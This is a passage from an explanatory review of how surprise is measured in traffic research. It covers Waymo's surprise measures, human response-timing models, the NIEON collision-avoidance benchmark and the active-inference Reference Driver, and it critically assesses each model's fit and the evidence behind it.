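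Surprise potential does not measure whether anyone was surprised, because it does not compare what happened with what an observer expected. When two cars drive steadily, one close behind the other, the potential is high because the follower would have had to brake if the lead car had, even though nothing surprising has happened. A car that suddenly swerves on an empty road is surprising, but the potential is low because there is nobody to react. Ding and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, but they mistakenly say that the Waymo paper also estimates potential. The Waymo measures compare an earlier forecast with what a vehicle then did, or with a forecast that takes that behavior into account.

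A smaller study did score recorded behavior against a forecast, but to find complex scenes. In *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Jaiswal (2026) trained a network to predict a compressed summary of the next 2.5 seconds of driving and used the prediction error as the complexity score. The score's average precision was 0.512. Chance gave 0.436, a constant-velocity forecast 0.438, and the same network with random weights 0.489, so most of the small gain over chance did not come from training.

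### Whose surprise, and whether it matters

The most serious objection to the Waymo measures is that a network's predictions may not match a driver's expectations, partly because the two have different information. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian no driver had noticed earlier, which would shock the driver behind. If a nearby Waymo car had already detected the pedestrian, its network might predict the braking and give it a low surprise score. Drivers also look away, and they learn the habits of the places where they drive. A network trained mainly in one city may give high surprise scores to behavior that is normal in another.

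The paper acknowledges that an observer's model of the world can be wrong, but it does not test whether the network's model resembles a driver's. In the James interview, Dinparastdjadid asserts that it can but does not show it. The 2022 patent has a more specific remedy for differences in view: it bases its forecasts on what an observer is likely to perceive. The 2023 paper describes no such restriction on its network's input.

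How much this matters depends on what the measure is used for. For finding conflicts, the third-party definition that Kusano and colleagues use avoids much of the difficulty, but it still requires a network that has learned local driving habits. Judging whether a car behaves predictably also requires a typical road user's expectations rather than one person's. But a claim that a particular driver was surprised at a given moment requires evidence about what that driver could see and was attending to.

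Dinparastdjadid and colleagues themselves raise the other objection, which is that surprising behavior may have nothing to do with the driver. For example, a pedestrian might dash across a path in a park beside a highway, or a car in the next lane might suddenly move farther away. They propose "relevance filtering," which would first select the road users who matter and then select which of their actions matter. In general, they would count an action only if it could affect what the driver is currently doing, but they leave the details and testing to later work.

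Counting only nearby road users would exclude the pedestrian in the park, but not the harmless car in the next lane. Mao's filters, set by hand for a single maneuver, kept only cut-ins in front of a faster follower. Surprise potential suggests a more general filter, in which an analyst would edit out the surprising movement and see whether the forecast for the other driver changes. If it stays the same, the movement probably didn't matter to that driver. Ding and colleagues did not test their method for this purpose, and its sensitivity to small edits would be a problem here too.

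## Surprise and the timing of human responses

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also proposed using surprise to model how quickly people respond to danger. Waymo had been working on that idea for some time. Nine months earlier, Engström, Shu-Yuan Liu, Dinparastdjadid and Camelia Simoiu had argued in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) that drivers in a conflict respond to whatever violates their expectations, and respond faster when the violation builds up faster. A journal version followed in 2024.

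### The trouble with a fixed reaction time

Researchers have traditionally treated a driver's response as a series of mental steps, from detecting something to identifying it, deciding what to do and acting. If the series always takes about the same time, a single number can describe it. In an influential 2000 paper, Green proposed response times of 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for expected events, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for surprise intrusions.

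Real response times depend heavily on the situation. In an earlier analysis, Engström pooled experiments in which a lead vehicle braked and found average response times from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the two vehicles when braking began explained 88% of the variance. Green has since also written about the limits of fixed response times.

The other difficulty is deciding when to start measuring response time. In a laboratory, the experimenter tells people to press the brake when a light comes on, so the measurement starts with the light. On the road, a driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, and may not react to its brake lights at all. In other cases, no single physical event marks the start of the conflict. For example, when a car on a side road approaches an intersection at a steady speed and fails to yield, the driver on the main road could have seen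 it long before there was any danger.

Engström and colleagues measure response time from the first surprising evidence, meaning the first thing the driver could see that contradicts their prior belief. For the car on the side road, this evidence might appear when the car could no longer stop in time without braking unusually hard. Evidence then accumulates until the driver's belief has changed enough to make them brake or swerve.

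Earlier models of rear-end conflicts used similar ideas, based on looming, the rate at which the image of the vehicle ahead expands on the driver's retina. A 2014 model by Markkula added up looming until the total reached a threshold. Engström and others (2018) and Bianchi Piccinini and others (2020) instead used the difference between the looming a driver expected and the actual looming.

The difference matters when a car ahead slows to turn off the road. The driver behind may deliberately close in, expecting the car to be gone in time. The growing looming is expected, so the driver has no reason to brake until the car stops halfway through its turn. A model that adds up all looming would predict braking too early. The 2022 paper extends the principle from looming to any behavior for which an analyst can state what the driver expected.

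### A model based on hand annotation

The simpler of the paper's two models needs a person to watch the video and mark two moments. T1, the stimulus onset, is when the first surprising evidence appears. T2, the stimulus end, is when the evidence has become clear enough that the driver should have changed their mind. The interval between them is the ramp-up time.

Annotators follow written rules for what counts as surprising. For example, brake lights are surprising on an open freeway but not near a visible queue. In rear-end conflicts, T2 is when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. For a cut-in, T1 is when the other car starts moving sideways and T2 is when it starts to cross the lane boundary. Engström and colleagues estimate that about thirty such scenario types cover most real events.

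They fitted the model to data from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their everyday driving. From a random selection of rear-end events, they examined 4 crashes and 56 near-crashes. They then dropped events in which the driver never responded, looked away or was drowsy, along with a few that had data problems. This left 36 events, and a straight line through them gave:

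response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Both times are measured in seconds from T1. If the surprise is immediate and complete, the model predicts a response after 0.63 seconds, about half of Green's 1.25 seconds. Each second of ramp-up adds 0.47 seconds to the predicted time.

The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variance in response time. The correlation may be somewhat inflated. Both intervals start at T1, so an annotator who marks T1 too late shortens both, which creates some correlation by itself. Engström and colleagues also chose the looming threshold partly because it improved the fit, and they call its exact value somewhat arbitrary. Nearly all the events were near-crashes, so the sample favors drivers who responded in time.

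A better test came from four driving simulator studies whose data had not been used in the fitting. Engström led one of them in 2010 and co-wrote two others, Aust and others (2013) and Nilsson and others (2018). The fourth was Markkula's 2014 study of truck drivers. In all four, a lead vehicle braked unexpectedly. The comparison used only each driver's first exposure, before they could learn to expect the braking.

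| Simulator study | Drivers | Ramp-up time (s) | Observed average response (s) | Predicted response (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson and others | 10 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Engström and others | 20 | 2.6 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
| Markkula | 48 | 2.9 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| Aust and others | 8 | 3.6 | 3.16 | 2.36 |

For the Aust study, the formula gives 0.63 + 0.47 × 3.6, or about 2.3 seconds, which is 0.8 seconds too short. This was the largest error, and the study had the fewest drivers. Three of the four ramp-up times were also longer than the SHRP2 sample's maximum of 2.2 seconds, so the model was extrapolating.

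The paper reports an R² of 0.62, meaning that the model explained 62% of the variance among the four averages. (The rounded values in the table give 0.66.) Green's 1.25 seconds has an R² of about −1.1, but no fixed response time could score above zero. An earlier looming model by Markkula and others reached 0.73 on the same four studies, though with only four data points, the difference between 0.62 and 0.73 means little. The results support a response time that depends on the situation, but they don't show that surprise predicts it better than looming does. The argument for surprise depends on its use in conflicts where looming is a poor guide, such as cut-ins, and the paper does not test the formula on human responses in those.

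### Replacing the annotator with a prediction model

Hand annotation is slow and leaves room for judgment, so Engström and colleagues also sketched an automatic version. MultiPath, the Waymo network described earlier, supplies a prior made one second before, and the program feeds the surprisal of the other car's actual lateral position into an evidence accumulation model:

dA/dt = k·s(t) + λA(t) + v(t)

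A is the accumulated evidence, s is the surprisal, and k sets how strongly surprisal raises A. The λ term is a leak. When λ is negative, old evidence fades unless new evidence replaces it. The last term, v, is random noise. The driver starts an evasive maneuver when A reaches 1.

Engström and colleagues apply this model to a single simulated cut-in. Surprisal stays near zero while the other car keeps to its lane, then climbs as the car moves into the tail of the prior, and A rises to the threshold. They present this as a demonstration and leave further study to later work.

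Engström and colleagues fitted the accumulator to response onsets that the annotated model had generated for cut-ins, so this was not an independent test. The annotated model's formula came from rear-end conflicts, which means its onsets for cut-ins were extrapolations. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Knowing When to Move*, their review of 28 publications on evidence accumulation in traffic. One obstacle to an independent test was that SHRP2 does not record the precise positions of other road users, which a network like MultiPath needs as input.

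The wider evidence for accumulation is fairly good. According to Bontje and colleagues, several comparisons suggest that it describes response timing better than a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary evidence. In one study of braking, though, an accumulator outperformed looming thresholds, but a statistical regression fitted the data better than the accumulator did. In most of the publications, the models were also never tested on new data.

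### What the 2023 measures could add

The accumulator uses surprisal, so its input has the above-zero minimum that Residual Information removes. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 paper calculates how this minimum would affect response times, but the effect can be estimated from the equation.

Suppose, for illustration, that surprisal in ordinary driving is 2 nats, k is 0.1 and λ is −0.5. Without noise, A settles at 0.4, where 0.1 × 2 equals 0.5 × A, so the simulated driver stays 40% of the way to an emergency maneuver. With Residual Information, A stays at zero as long as the car is exactly where the network predicted was most likely. Small deviations would still raise A slightly. If the prior is an accurate bell curve, Residual Information averages 0.5 nats, which would hold A at about 0.1.

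The floor causes trouble because it changes with the network's confidence. If the forecast becomes 2.7 times as wide, surprisal at its center rises by 1 nat. A constant floor would do no harm, because lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.6 in the Residual Information version would give the same response times.

Suppose a cut-in suddenly raises Residual Information from zero to 8 nats and keeps it there. The table compares the two inputs, with the threshold for Residual Information set to 0.6 so that they agree when the floor is 2.

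| Surprisal in ordinary driving | Response time using surprisal | Response time using Residual Information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.94 s | 0.94 s |
| 3 nats | 0.58 s | 0.94 s |
| 5 nats | Maneuver starts before the cut-in | 0.94 s |

With surprisal, a vaguer forecast makes the simulated driver respond sooner to an equally unexpected event, and a vague enough forecast triggers a maneuver when nothing has happened. Uncertain drivers may react faster too, so experiments are needed to determine which input matches human responses better. However, the minimum surprisal also depends on the unit of length or the bin size, which cannot affect a real driver.

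There is no known published test of this substitution. A test would require recordings of real conflicts that include the positions of all nearby road users and the moment when the driver responded. Researchers could then fit one accumulator per measure and compare the accumulators' predictions on events not used for fitting.

### The NIEON benchmark

Waymo adopted the annotated model as part of a benchmark called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), which simulates what an attentive, sober driver would do when somebody else causes a conflict. The annotated model determines when the simulated driver responds, and a separate model determines how they brake or swerve.

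*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON. Before Waymo runs cars without a human driver in a new area, it tests its software and NIEON in the same simulated conflicts. It groups these scenarios by type of conflict and road user. In every group, the software must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events likely to cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues also vary NIEON's response time and check that its collision rate changes, to make sure that performance affects the results in these scenarios.

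They also use response time to set how strict the test is. Lowering the formula's intercept (0.63 in the SHRP2 fit) makes the modeled human driver that the software is compared with respond sooner. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. Kusano and colleagues compare this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The comparison is approximate, because changing the intercept shifts every response time by the same amount, while response times in the SHRP2 data varied more when the ramp-up was long.

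In some respects NIEON is better than any person. It never looks away from the road, as all drivers sometimes do. Waymo also tests it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. However, its timing for pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic depends on a formula fitted to 36 rear-end events.

Waymo has also compared its software with the NIEON benchmark in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. According to Waymo (2022), NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions in simulation and the software prevented 75%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, give the number of conflicts as 16, so these percentages correspond to 10 and 12 collisions. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. These results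 don't show whether attentive people would have responded when NIEON did.

### Surprise in the Reference Driver

ReD, the reference driver that Waymo introduced in June 2026, covers the whole maneuver as well as its timing. It is based on research by Waymo and Delft University of Technology, published in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep their observations close to the ones they expect and prefer. A driver, for example, expects and prefers to make progress, stay in lane and not crash.

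The simulated driver always has a plan covering the next six seconds. Every 0.2 seconds, it goes through four steps:

1. It estimates where the other vehicle is and how fast it is moving. It cannot detect looming below a set threshold, so it notices distant braking late.
2. It generates 75 possible futures for the other vehicle, favoring those that follow traffic norms such as yielding. Once the vehicle breaks a norm, this preference weakens.
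3. It computes how badly its current plan would turn out across those futures. This is the surprise, which it adds to a running total.
4. If the total has reached a threshold, it makes a new plan. Otherwise it extends the old one.

Schumann and colleagues define surprise as the Residual Information of the plan's "pragmatic value," citing the 2023 paper:

ε = H·max log p(o) − Σ E[log p(o)]

Here p(o) expresses how much the driver prefers an observation o, and H is the number of time steps in the plan. The first term is the best score possible for any plan, and the second is the current plan's expected score, added up over its steps. Like the original measure, this one is zero when the best possible outcome occurs, but its probabilities describe what the driver wants to observe rather than where another car is likely to go.

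This changes which events count as surprising. If a car in the next lane suddenly moves farther away, the 2023 measures give it a high score, but ReD's surprise hardly changes because the current plan still works. The 2023 measures may give a low score when a tailgated car slows for a red light, but ReD's surprise rises as soon as the plan leads to a collision. Schumann and colleagues point out that this solves the relevance problem that the 2023 paper left open. However, the score no longer measures how unusual another road user's behavior was, so it could not replace the original measures in a search for surprising maneuvers.

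The published version of ReD also lacks a learned prediction model. It makes forecasts using simple vehicle physics with random noise, plus norms that the researchers coded by hand for each scenario. Waymo describes ReD as fully automated, with no need for hand-coded rules or human annotation, which is more than the published model achieves.

### How well the Reference Driver matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three kinds of conflict. For a braking lead vehicle, they used Engström's pooled experiments on response times and measurements of how hard drivers braked in two sets of real-world recordings. For an oncoming car that veers into the driver's lane, they used a simulator study at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 drivers in each of three versions. They adjusted 13 of the model's parameters by hand to fit these two scenarios.

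The third scenario was the best test of the model because Schumann and colleagues did not adjust the model to fit it. In a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, a car turned right on red into the driver's path, either after stopping at the line or without stopping. Schumann and colleagues used only each participant's first encounter, which gave 26 responses for each version. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the participants, the model usually avoided the car that stopped first and often hit the one that didn't.

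The model's response times vary less than people's, probably because one set of parameters represents many different drivers. In the Leeds scenario, the model failed to reproduce how steering times changed with the angle of the oncoming car. The tests also involved only one other vehicle, which never reacted to the driver's actions.

Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without evidence accumulation, it responded much too quickly in all three scenarios. Without the assumption that others follow norms, it responded earlier at the intersection and avoided nearly every collision, unlike the human drivers. In the Leeds scenario, removing the assumption made responses slightly slower. The intersection result is some of the best evidence for the idea behind the 2022 paper, since it suggests that people respond late partly because they expect the other car to yield.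 None of the seven reduced models replaced Residual Information with another measure of surprise, so the study does not show whether the choice of measure matters.

Schumann and colleagues also tested a learned model called ADAPT in the Leeds scenario. It reproduced human behavior poorly, and they suggest that its training data contained too few emergencies. The test was whether ADAPT could imitate the driver who has to respond, not whether it could predict the other car, so the result doesn't rule out using a network to supply a driver's expectations. They suggest that later versions could use learned models to generate the possible futures in step 2, so that a trained network would again be used to calculate surprise.
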